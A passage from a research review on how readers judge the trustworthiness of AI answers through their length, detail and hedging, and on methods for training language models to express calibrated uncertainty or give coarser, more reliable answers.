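When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, and made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, 65% of people who saw only the answer wrote a follow-up question, compared with 28% of those who also saw an explanation.

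Some readers treated a short answer as a warning. Twenty-eight participants said they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one wrote, "One sentence answers felt incomplete". But Theta's answers were short only because the researchers had deleted the explanations, so these readers distrusted right and wrong answers alike.

An explanation adds reasons as well as words, so this experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. It also left out most of the natural variation in length. ChatGPT's first responses to the questions ranged from 48 to 213 words, so Kim and colleagues told it to write a single paragraph of no more than 180 words to make the responses comparable.

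*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of detail more directly. It asked 304 people to rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI system's response. A low-detail response contained one source, one key fact and at most one statistic. A high-detail response contained at least two of each.

Detailed responses changed more minds than low-detail ones. After adjusting for other factors, the odds of switching sides were about 2.4 times as high, and people moved about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position. On the factual claims, the share of people who took the correct side rose from 63% before the response to 80% after it.

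However, the AI was always right about the factual claims, so readers were right to follow it. The experiment can't show whether they would have believed a detailed mistake just as readily. It also defined detail more broadly than names, dates and separate facts. People may have found the detailed responses convincing because those responses cited more sources, which would be a good reason to trust them if the sources were reliable.

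### How readers respond to stated confidence

Readers trust an answer less when its wording expresses doubt. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people trusted answers with "I am not sure" the least, followed by "I am somewhat sure" and then "I am sure". This held for all three models, with Bayes factors above 100.

To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's own confidence, the researchers then kept only the cases in which it did. For example, if a model had low confidence in an answer, they kept the estimates of people who had read "I am not sure" and dropped those of people who had read "I am sure". In these cases, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy than they had been with default explanations. Readers were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models.

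Readers could recognize a doubtful answer, but this did not help them choose better answers to the exam questions because they usually didn't know enough to replace it. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. In everyday use, a reader who doubts an answer can look it up, so a warning could be more useful than it was here. The estimate comes from cases selected after the fact. New readers who saw only matched wording might learn to rely on it more, or might stop noticing it.

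Wu and colleagues tested tone separately from detail, using responses that were hedged ("might", "possibly"), neutral, or assertive ("clearly", "without a doubt"). Compared with hedged responses, neutral ones moved people 5.8 points further towards the AI's position and assertive ones moved them 3.4 points further. Neutral responses also made people more likely to switch sides than hedged ones did, but assertive responses did not. Responses were therefore more persuasive without hedging, but assertive language did not add to the effect.

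People moved away from the AI's position after about 23% of hedged responses, compared with about 18% of neutral or assertive ones. Wu and colleagues had added the hedges to factual answers that were all correct, so readers who took the hedges seriously were worse off. Paying attention to hedges helps readers only when the hedges match the model's own uncertainty.

### Mistakes that readers catch

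Readers do better when an answer contains something they can check. Three of the twelve wrong explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with the self-contradictory explanations 70% of the time and with the consistent wrong ones 83% of the time. Because only three explanations contradicted themselves, the difference may partly reflect the questions those explanations answered. Links to sources also lowered agreement with wrong answers, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

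Detail can therefore help readers catch a mistake, whether or not it reflects the model's confidence. Here, readers could see the mistake from the population figures. If the explanation had said only that Brazil is by far the largest country on the continent, they would have had nothing to check the claim against.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, looked for the output length at which people catch the most mistakes. They gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems, each with an analysis and a conclusion written by GPT-5. The researchers had reversed seven of the conclusions but left the analysis unchanged. They sorted the outputs, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people caught 25% of the wrong outputs in the short group, 54% in the medium group and 31% in the long group.

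This is weak evidence for an ideal length. The three groups had only seven wrong outputs between them, little more than two each on average. Each length also went with different problems, so one group may have contained easier mistakes. The uncertainty intervals overlap, at 13% to 42% for short outputs and 36% to 71% for medium ones. In these mistakes, the conclusion contradicted the reasoning above it, a clue that readers seldom get when a model is wrong about a date. One participant noticed that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end".

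A reasoning trace gives readers far more text to examine. Devic and colleagues found that a long trace is a sign of a wrong answer, so readers who see the trace might in principle judge answers better. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the effect of traces and other explanations on high-school graduates. Their participants judged eight answers to university-entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, four right and four wrong. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve, and they earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw a different kind of explanation:

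| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are right. Their figures support this for one-sided arguments, but less so for traces, because people who saw the trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the researchers call *false trust*, was highest in the group that saw only the answer, at 47%. It was 42% in the group that saw the trace and lowest, at 41%, in the group that saw arguments on both sides.

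None of these differences is well established. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements by 25 people, so gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests in the main text.

They also asked whether each explanation had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, those figures were 36% and 67%. Traces that people found unhelpful were more often attached to wrong answers, so the traces seem to have contained some sign of the error. Readers may have been reacting to excessive length, confused reasoning or something else. A summary of the trace may leave that sign out.

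### What readers assume about AI

People also judge an answer's confidence by its precision and by who or what gave it. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014), in *Show Me the Numbers*, reported that people take a more precise estimate as a sign that the other person is more confident. This is sensible with human speakers. The Chicago students in Yaniv and Foster's study, for example, chose their most precise scale mainly for questions they could answer. With a language model, the same habit would make "22 March 1958" seem surer than "1958", even if the model would give a different day on the next try.

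Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, studied how confident people think a human and a machine are when both behave the same way. In the first of seven experiments, 113 people watched another person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a striped pattern. The researchers generated both sets of choices by the same procedure, with the same accuracy and response times. After each choice, participants rated how confident the person or robot had been from 0 to 100, and the ratings averaged 54 for the robot and 46 for the person.

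The gap remained when the researchers dropped the pictures of the agents and just called one of them a computer algorithm (57 against 48). It was smaller when the agents had to say which of two countries had the larger population (63 against 59). There was no overall gap when the agents judged emotions from photographs of faces.

Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people see machines as confident on tasks they expect machines to do well. They first showed people two algorithms, one 79% accurate and the other 54%, then made both equally accurate. People still rated the algorithm that had been more accurate as more confident (59 versus 55).

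When response times varied, people also took faster choices as a sign of confidence in every experiment that measured this. That could mislead them about a chatbot, whose speed depends partly on the computers that run it. Colombatto and Fleming did not show anyone text from a language model, so their results can't be applied directly to length or detail. But the results suggest that people may read an unhedged factual answer as more confident when they believe it comes from an AI system.

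Access to an AI's advice can also make people less willing to admit they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who were asked difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice would be wrong. With the advice available, people almost stopped declining, whether they had asked for it or it appeared on the screen unrequested. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without the advice, but were nearly twice as confident.

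When right answers earned a reward and wrong ones a penalty, people followed the AI's advice less and declined to answer more often. They still declined far less often than people who had no AI to consult. Because the advice was always wrong, Marcoccia and colleagues could measure the harm bad answers do, but not whether readers can tell bad answers from good ones. The fact-checking task couldn't test this either, because its AI was always right.

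### Testing readers on natural answers

None of these experiments let a model's answers vary naturally in detail and then asked readers to find the weak ones. Researchers could run such a test with one kind of question, such as requests for short biographies, half of famous people and half of obscure ones. A current model would answer with no instruction about length, and readers would see its answers unedited. The researchers would also ask each question ten more times to measure how far the model's answers agreed, and check the facts in every answer shown to readers.

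Each participant would read 20 of these answers, without looking anything up, and estimate how likely the main claims were to be right. A second group would see only the questions. If their estimates were just as accurate, the first group would have been judging only by how obscure each person sounded. A third group would read the answers rewritten so that all had the same length and level of detail, with the main claims unchanged. If the first group's estimates were more accurate than the third group's, the differences in length and detail must have helped.

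A study of whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones should also measure how well length and detail alone separate the two. If length has an AUROC of 0.5, it does no better than chance, so readers would lose nothing by ignoring it, and their failure to spot mistakes would be due to the answers. If length has an AUROC of 0.75 and readers manage only 0.55, they are missing information they could learn to use.

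Vague answers need separate treatment because they are easier to get right. "She was born in the nineteenth century" may be true even if the model knows almost nothing about the woman. A reader can be right to trust that sentence but may not realize how little the model knows. Participants should also estimate whether the model could give the exact date. The researchers can then ask the model for the date and compare its answers with those estimates.

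A more practical test would let each participant check five of the 20 answers. If five are wrong, someone who checks at random will find 1.25 of them on average. This would show whether readers do better than that, and whether they waste their checks on short answers that are right. As in any test of length, the researchers should report hedged answers and refusals separately.

Practice might matter too. A person who has seen only a few answers from a model can't know whether 60 words is short for that model. Some participants should first read 50 of its answers and learn which were right. If only this group improved, natural variation in length and detail could help regular users of a model, at least until an update changed how it writes.

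## Stating doubt in words

Readers can understand "I'm not sure" without any experience of a model, but they need that experience to interpret length and vagueness well. A hedge can also apply to a single claim in a long answer. These are good reasons to prefer hedges as a sign of uncertainty, provided that models hedge when, and only when, they are unsure. Models currently do this poorly, though training can improve it.

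### How often models hedge

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and versions of LLaMA-2 and Claude. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers expressed any confidence or doubt. When prompted to express one or the other, the models did so in 65% of answers, but they expressed certainty more often than doubt. Answers worded with certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. The hedges were therefore informative, but nearly half of the answers worded with certainty were wrong.

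Zhou and colleagues trace the overconfidence partly to RLHF, because they found that human raters are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied small models that had only been pretrained, including one they trained entirely on Classical Chinese texts. That model's predictions distinguished real history from fiction to some extent, since descriptions of invented events had 2.4 times the perplexity of descriptions of real ones. Its wording didn't reflect this difference, as it expressed doubt in 8.3% of its answers to familiar kinds of question but only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones.

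Chen and colleagues attribute this to the polite conventions of the training texts, in which officials often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer. The model had learned to use such phrases where they were customary. When the researchers gave it a made-up report that the envoy Zhang Qian had brought the art of flight back from India, it wrote next that the emperor was greatly pleased.

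Four versions of GPT-2, trained on English web pages, hedged about 4% of the time on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. Three Japanese models, trained on Wikipedia and other web text, almost never hedged. None of the eight models hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions. The researchers acknowledge that the Chinese result is only suggestive, because it comes from seven snapshots of one training run. The study was also limited by its use of set phrases to detect doubt and by the size of its models, the largest of which had 1.6 billion parameters. Still, the results fit the earlier suggestion that pretraining teaches a model to imitate the uncertainty of the people who wrote its training text rather than express its own.

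### Scoring the match between hedges and uncertainty

Counting hedges can't show whether they are in the right places. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, therefore compared two numbers for each claim. *Decisiveness* is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only by its wording, and a language model estimated it. *Confidence* is the share of 20 further samples that don't contradict the claim. The score for an answer is:

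faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over its claims

Suppose a model states "14 March 1879" without hedging, but only 40% of its samples are compatible with that date. Decisiveness is 1, confidence is 0.4 and faithfulness is 0.4. If the model adds a hedge that readers take to mean a 40% chance, faithfulness rises to 1.

A model that is sure of nearly everything could score well without hedging. To prevent this, Yona, Aharoni and Geva sort answers into ten bands of confidence, average the faithfulness within each band and give every band equal weight. They call the result *conditional mean faithful generation*, or cMFG. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5, because its faithfulness in each band equals its confidence. The researchers use 0.5 as the baseline for wording that has no relation to confidence.

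That baseline is too low for some kinds of wording that are unrelated to confidence. If a model hedged every answer in a way that suggested a 50% chance, the gap between decisiveness and confidence would run from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25. The model would score 0.75, although readers couldn't tell from its hedges which answers it was unsure of. So a score near 0.5 is poor, but even a score of 0.7 may not mean that a model's wording tracks its confidence.

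The researchers tested five models from the Gemini and GPT families on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, and on Natural Questions, which come from real users. The table gives the range of cMFG across the models:

| Instruction | PopQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 0.52–0.54 | 0.54–0.57 |
| Give a coarser answer if unsure | 0.51–0.53 | 0.53–0.54 |
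| Hedge if unsure | 0.51–0.70 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Hedge if unsure, with examples | 0.52–0.63 | 0.53–0.57 |

With the ordinary instruction, none of the models hedged. When told to hedge, they sometimes did, but even in two of the best-scoring cases, the decisiveness of their answers was only weakly correlated with their confidence. They hedged some answers they were sure of and flatly stated some they were unsure of.

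We can learn little about coarser answers from the low scores in the second row. A model that replaces "14 March 1879" with "1879" might raise its confidence from 0.4 to 0.95, and the faithfulness of that answer would rise by the same amount. But cMFG weights every confidence band equally, so moving an answer from a low band to a high one does not raise the score. A model that never hedged would still score about 0.5, even if it gave coarser answers exactly when it should.

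### Better prompts

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 16 models and ten sets of questions. When the models weren't asked to express uncertainty, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of several simple prompts for each set of questions, their average scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.62.

The researchers then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system prompts that described the answering model as very good at judging its own confidence and gave it examples of hedges. These prompts raised average scores by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a simple request to hedge and 0.75 with the new prompts. Prompts with the examples but not the description scored 0.68 or 0.69, so most of the improvement came from the examples. Since a model could also reach 0.75 by hedging everything equally, the score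 alone doesn't show that GPT-4o mini hedged the answers it was unsure of.

### Training models to state their confidence

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning to make a Llama model with 8 billion parameters state a probability *p* that its answer is right. The reward is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is:

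q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

The average score is highest when the model's stated confidence equals its chance of being right. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if it states 60% confidence, and 0.20 if it states 100%.

After training, the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 50% fell from 88.5% to 3.2% on 500 questions that require several steps of reasoning. Accuracy rose from 24.5% to 27.4%. Part of the fall in confident wrong answers came from the model stating lower confidence overall, as its average dropped from 87% to 40% in one evaluation. But the model also got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its average confidence was 9 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones before training, and 16 to 36 points higher afterwards, depending on the set of questions.

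In a second version, the model wrote a marker in its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and scored 0 with it. If the model has a chance *q* of being right, its average score is 7q − 2 without the marker and 3.5q with it, so using the marker gives a higher average score when q is below 57%. In a test on 1,100 questions, the trained model marked 73% of its wrong answers and 41% of its right ones. Neither version produces hedges in ordinary prose. Users may never see a marker in the reasoning, but software can use it to decide when to search for more information.

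Guo and colleagues trained the model towards accuracy. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, mainly aimed for a match with the model's own uncertainty. Their model attaches a confidence number to each sentence, and it earns more reward when those numbers are close to the agreement among its samples. It also predicts what share of its numbers will be close enough. For answers whose numbers match better than average, the researchers multiply that part of the learning signal by 1 + Z, where:

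Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If the model predicts 90% and the actual share is 80%, Z is 0.99 and the signal nearly doubles. If the actual share is 40%, Z is 0.75. This is meant to favour answers in which the model judged its own performance accurately.

In a separate step, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites the answer and turns the numbers into hedges. Liu and colleagues trained on only 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on ten sets of questions, including mathematics and science. They used a revised form of cMFG, which should not depend as much on how a model's confidence is distributed:

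| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, score | Qwen3-8B, score | Llama, accuracy | Qwen, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 | 31% | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 | 28% | 51% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 | 40% | 59% |
| With self-prediction, as numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 | 41% | 57% |
| The same, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 | 41% | 57% |

The method also beat much larger models given the MetaFaith prompt, including Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70) and GPT-5 (0.61). Those models had no comparable training, and newer versions have since replaced them. Although the smaller model was more faithful about its uncertainty, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right far more often, on 78% of questions.

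The first row for Llama may not be comparable with the others, because the original model's scores on all ten sets of questions are identical to those that *MetaFaith* reported under the older form of cMFG. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't depend on that row. The trained models' numbers also matched their uncertainty about equally well at every level of confidence, which a model that hedged everything equally could not achieve.

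These are the best results so far for explicit doubt. They show that a model can learn to report its uncertainty accurately and that software can put the report into words. But a second model wrote the hedges, so the results don't show whether the trained model would choose good ones by itself.

### The cost of withholding answers

Yona, Geva and Matias argue that a model should give a doubtful answer rather than abstain. They say no available signal separates right answers from wrong ones well enough, so abstaining would withhold too many right answers. In the studies they reviewed, confidence signals on realistic factual questions mostly had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85.

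They used a simulation to show what this means in practice. It had 25,000 imaginary answers, of which 25% were wrong. The confidence scores were almost perfectly calibrated but had an AUROC of only 0.71. To cut wrong answers from 25% of all questions to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it would still have to withhold about 28%, and the cost fell below 5% only when AUROC reached 0.95. For every 100 questions in the main simulation, the result looks like this:

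| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 36 | 5 |
| Answers withheld | 39 | 20 |

The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Of the 41 answers users would see, 5 (12%) are wrong. Lowering that figure to 5% would mean withholding even more right answers.

Yona, Geva and Matias propose that the model give the 59 doubtful answers too, with hedges that match its confidence. They would count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model stated it confidently. They compare the hedged answers to a doctor's working hypotheses, which patients can trust without assuming that the doctor knows everything. They think matching hedges to confidence is more achievable than eliminating errors. A model can't always detect that it is wrong, but its uncertainty is a fact about the model itself, and it can be trained to report it.

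However, hedging doesn't improve the AUROC. The user would receive 39 right answers that would otherwise be lost, along with 20 wrong ones, and the hedges would do little to tell them apart. The user, rather than the model, would then decide which answers to rely on. This helps someone who can check the answer or tolerate a mistake. It is less clear that it helps someone who can do neither, like the exam-question readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, who seldom had a better answer of their own.

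### Objections and replies

Yona, Geva and Matias argue that faithful uncertainty prevents a model from escaping blame by hedging every answer, because each hedge has to match the model's confidence in that answer. Researchers will need a stricter measure than cMFG to enforce this, since a model that hedges uniformly can still score 0.75.

Confident mistakes are a more serious problem, because a model that expresses its uncertainty faithfully will state them without a hedge. Yona, Geva and Matias accept this and say that only more knowledge can correct such errors. If the trend that Tan and colleagues found in larger models continues, models will hedge a shrinking share of their remaining mistakes.

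Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers and may find constant hedging irritating. But the proposal concerns factual questions, not creative writing, and a model can limit its hedge to one date or one line of code. This would make hedging less intrusive, but developers would still have a commercial incentive to make models sound decisive. If raters mark down doubt, as Zhou and colleagues found, developers who train on those ratings will get models that hedge too little.

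Some researchers think that models already represent which statements are true, and that better tools for reading their internal states could separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias support work on such tools but doubt that models represent the truth of every obscure fact. They point out that methods for detecting truth inside models have often failed on new material. If someone found a signal with an AUROC of 0.95, models could abstain from doubtful answers without withholding many right ones, and the case for hedging would be much weaker.

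A model with a search engine still needs to know what it doesn't know, because it has to decide when to search and whether to believe the results. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, searching for every question in the trivia dataset TriviaQA lowered accuracy from 54.8% to 43.0%, apparently because the retrieved text misled the model on questions it could already answer.

Yona, Geva and Matias raise the hardest problem themselves and leave it open. A model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions a rare name, instead of using its own uncertainty. Fixed training examples make this more likely, because the right label changes as the model learns. An example that teaches the model to say "I don't know" about a fact it knows trains it to express doubt it doesn't have. The method of Liu and colleagues partly avoids this by comparing the stated confidence with the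 model's own samples, but the model could still score well by learning which topics usually produce disagreement among its samples.

### What a hedge leaves open

A single hedge doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or the question is unclear, and the user should respond differently in each case. Yona, Geva and Matias suggest wording that identifies the cause, such as "It depends on what you meant" or "I do not recall".

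The strength of a hedge can be unclear too. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) examines how models' use of such phrases differs from people's. On one set of science questions, it links GPT-4o's "I think" to a probability of 0.71 and its "almost certain" to 0.68. Most readers would expect "almost certain" to mean a much higher probability than "I think".

A hedge can also cover too much, as "probably 14 March 1879" does when only the day and month are in doubt. In the earlier example of five tries, the model's confidence was 40% in the full date, 60% in March and 100% in the year. If it expressed 40% confidence in the whole date, its faithfulness score would be perfect, yet a reader might reasonably doubt the year.

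The model could instead answer "In 1879, probably in March and possibly on the 14th". This expresses the right amount of doubt about each part, but uses ten words where the date alone uses three. Answering "1879" would need no hedging words, because it leaves out everything the model was unsure of.

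## Teaching models to be only as specific as they can support

If a model is sure that Einstein was born in 1879 but unsure of the day, "1879" is a better answer than a guess at the full date or "I don't know". Models rarely give such answers on their own, so researchers have tried combining several answers into one, editing a finished text, and training the model to choose the right level of detail itself.

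### Combining several answers

Yona and colleagues designed a method called *decoding with response aggregation*, or DRAG. It samples several answers to a question, then asks a language model for the most specific answer that fits all of them. When they asked ChatGPT for Mark Bils's date of birth, it gave three dates, which DRAG should combine into "1958". If the sampled answers are Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, DRAG should return "Germany", whereas a majority vote would choose Hamburg. If the answers have nothing useful in common, DRAG should return "I don't know".

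Most tests would mark "1958" wrong because they accept only the full date. Yona and colleagues therefore built GRANOLA-EQ, a set of 12,452 questions that each have several correct answers, ordered from most to least specific. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the answers are "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England". Google's PaLM 2 model wrote the less specific answers, using short descriptions from Wikidata. The researchers checked 358 answers by hand and found them all true, though a few were trivial, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer.

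An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level. It also gets a score for informativeness:

informativeness = e^(−λ(i − 1))

Here *i* is 1 for the most specific answer, 2 for the next most specific and so on, and λ sets how quickly the score falls as *i* increases. A wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0.

With ordinary decoding, the medium-sized PaLM 2 model got 50% of the questions wrong. Letting it say "I don't know" and using DRAG each cut this to between 35% and 37%, but DRAG left far fewer questions unanswered. With DRAG, the model abstained on 7% of questions and gave a right but coarse answer to 20%. When it could say "I don't know" instead, it abstained on about 20% and gave a right but coarse answer to only 5%.

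Some correct coarse answers may be lucky guesses. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could guess "Russia" as the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name, whereas guessing the city would be much harder. A correct coarse answer is therefore weaker evidence that the model knows anything about the person.

### Editing a long answer claim by claim

DRAG works best on questions with one short answer, but a biography can contain dozens of claims, some much more doubtful than others. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, give the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which wrongly said in 2023 that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Saying only that the telescope had taken pictures of such planets would have avoided the mistake. Their method, *Selective Abstraction*, makes this kind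 of change in four steps:

1. The model writes an answer in the usual way.
2. It splits the answer into separate claims, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, Poland".
3. It rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100. If a rating is below a chosen threshold, the model writes broader versions of the claim ("born in Poland", "born in Europe") and rates those too. The software keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, or drops the claim if none does.
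4. The model turns the remaining claims back into continuous text.

A higher threshold removes more mistakes but also more information, so Goren and colleagues measure both. *Risk* is the share of claims that an automated checker can't support from Wikipedia. *Coverage* is the share of the original information that remains. To calculate it, they measure how far each claim narrows down the possibilities:

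information = 1 − log(number of people who fit the claim) / log(number of all people)

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing "London" with "England" keeps about 70% of the claim's information, while deleting the claim keeps none.

*AURC* is the area under the curve of risk plotted against coverage at every threshold. If risk rose in a straight line from 0% at zero coverage to 20% at full coverage, the AURC would be ½ × 1 × 0.20 = 0.10. A lower AURC means less of the text is wrong for the same amount of information.

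Goren and colleagues tested five models to compare making doubtful claims broader with deleting them. Making them broader lowered AURC by an average of 20.68% on requests for biographies and 13.24% on questions about a wide range of subjects. The largest percentage reduction was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies, where AURC was already low and fell from 0.116 to 0.075. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model that made many more mistakes, AURC fell by a smaller percentage but a larger amount, from 0.604 to 0.446.

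The proportional gain was a poor guide to usefulness. Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 100 edited answers with the unedited ones, without knowing which was which. It judged each pair three times, and the majority verdict favored the edited answer in 58 pairs and the unedited one in 21, with 21 ties. But for answers from GPT-5.2, the edited version won 3 times and lost 12. GPT-5.2's original answers were often about as accurate as the edited ones, so the editing removed useful details for little benefit.

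A strict threshold can leave little information in an answer. When gpt-oss-20b wrote about the film director George Cukor, a threshold of 75 changed his exact date of birth to "in the 1890s". At a threshold of 98, the biography kept 18% of its information and included the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." Even then, the checker found no support for one claim in six.

Another test also found only a small advantage over deletion when the original text was good. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, had GPT-5.4 answer 2,280 prompts and split the answers into 11,705 claims. Their software could keep a claim, replace it with one broader version or delete it. A supported claim scored 1 if kept as written and 0.6 if broadened, a deleted claim scored 0, and an unsupported claim lost 1 point. The average scores were:

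| Method | Score per claim |
|---|---|
| Leave the answer unchanged | 0.846 |
| Withhold whole answers when in doubt | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 0.902 |
| Broaden or delete doubtful claims | 0.913 |

The evidence supported 92% of the claims before any editing, so there was little left to improve. The published totals imply that the software broadened only about 260 claims, roughly 2% of the total. Huang and colleagues also chose to value a broader claim at 0.6, and a lower value would have made the advantage of broadening claims over deleting them even smaller.

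### Training on the level where answers agree

Both methods add work every time someone asks a question. Ellinger and Groh instead fine-tuned models to give a suitably coarse answer on the first attempt. They used four open models with 1.2 to 31 billion parameters: LFM2.5-1.2B, Ministral 3 3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B.

The main training questions asked when and where famous people were born and died. Each model answered every question 20 times. Software then found the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 answers supported. Suppose 8 answers give Einstein's birthday as 14 March 1879, 11 give other days in 1879, and one gives a day in 1880. No day has enough support, but 19 answers agree on the year, so the value is "1879". The software rewrote the model's answers to state only that value, and the researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. If no value had enough support,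 they trained it to say "I don't know".

This is much like the minimum-confidence rule that fitted most of the Haifa students' choices, with the minimum set at 80%. The software doesn't use the correct answer when selecting a value, because the aim is to teach the model to report what it already tends to say.

Each model therefore got different training examples. Gemma's included 1,318 full dates and 105 "I don't know" answers, while those for LFM, the smallest model, included 89 full dates and 748 "I don't know" answers.

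For questions about other subjects, such as who founded a company, Ellinger and Groh tested whether the model could distinguish the right answers in GRANOLA-EQ from wrong ones. A right answer passed if the model gave it a higher probability than each of 20 wrong answers of the same kind, under three wordings of the question. They then trained the model to give the most specific answer that passed, provided that all the less specific ones had passed too. Fewer than 90 questions per model met this standard, so they made up only a small part of the training.

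### What a coarse date is worth

A model that always answered "in the last thousand years" would often be right and never useful. To judge whether training had helped, Ellinger and Groh needed a score that rewards both accuracy and precision. For dates, they start from a span of 1,000 years and measure how far the answer narrows it:

score for a right answer = log(1,000 / width in years) / log(1,000 × 365)

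| Answer | Score if right |
|---|---|
| Full date | 1.00 |
| Month and year | 0.73 |
| Year | 0.54 |
| Decade | 0.36 |
| Century | 0.18 |

Any wrong answer scores −1, however vague it is, and "I don't know" scores 0.

Suppose a model's full date has a 40% chance of being right and its year a 90% chance. The average scores would be:

full date: 0.40 × 1 − 0.60 × 1 = −0.20

year: 0.90 × 0.54 − 0.10 × 1 = 0.39

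The year is the best answer, and the full date scores worse than "I don't know". If *p* is the chance that the full date is right, the date's average score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This exceeds 0.39 only when *p* is above about 69%.

By the same arithmetic, a vague answer has to be more reliable than a precise one to score better than "I don't know", because it earns less when right but loses just as much when wrong. A full date needs a chance of being right above 50%, a year above 65%, and a century above 85%.

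Judged by this score, the training rule requires too much agreement for precise answers and too little for very vague ones. If 15 of 20 answers gave the same day and 18 gave the same year, the rule would choose the year. But if agreement matched accuracy, the full date would score 0.50 and the year only 0.39. The rule can also choose a century with only 80% support, which would score slightly less than "I don't know".

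### Results on dates and places

Ellinger and Groh tested each model on famous people who were not in its training examples. They compared the fine-tuned model with the original, with DRAG and with a fixed limit that cut every finer answer back to one level, such as the year. They chose the limit that scored best on the test itself, which makes it a demanding comparison. Each cell gives the average score for dates, then for places:

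| Model | Original | DRAG | Best fixed limit | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM | −0.74 / −0.34 | −0.36 / −0.35 | 0.03 / −0.08 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| Ministral | −0.24 / −0.12 | −0.33 / 0.17 | 0.15 / −0.04 | 0.30 / 0.05 |
| Qwen | 0.20 / −0.19 | 0.36 / 0.18 | 0.29 / −0.08 | 0.38 / 0.12 |
| Gemma | −0.03 / 0.19 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.30 / 0.19 | 0.16 / 0.17 |

Fine-tuning improved on the original in every case except Gemma's answers about places, where the small drop could be due to chance. It needed only a single answer to do this, whereas DRAG combined 20.

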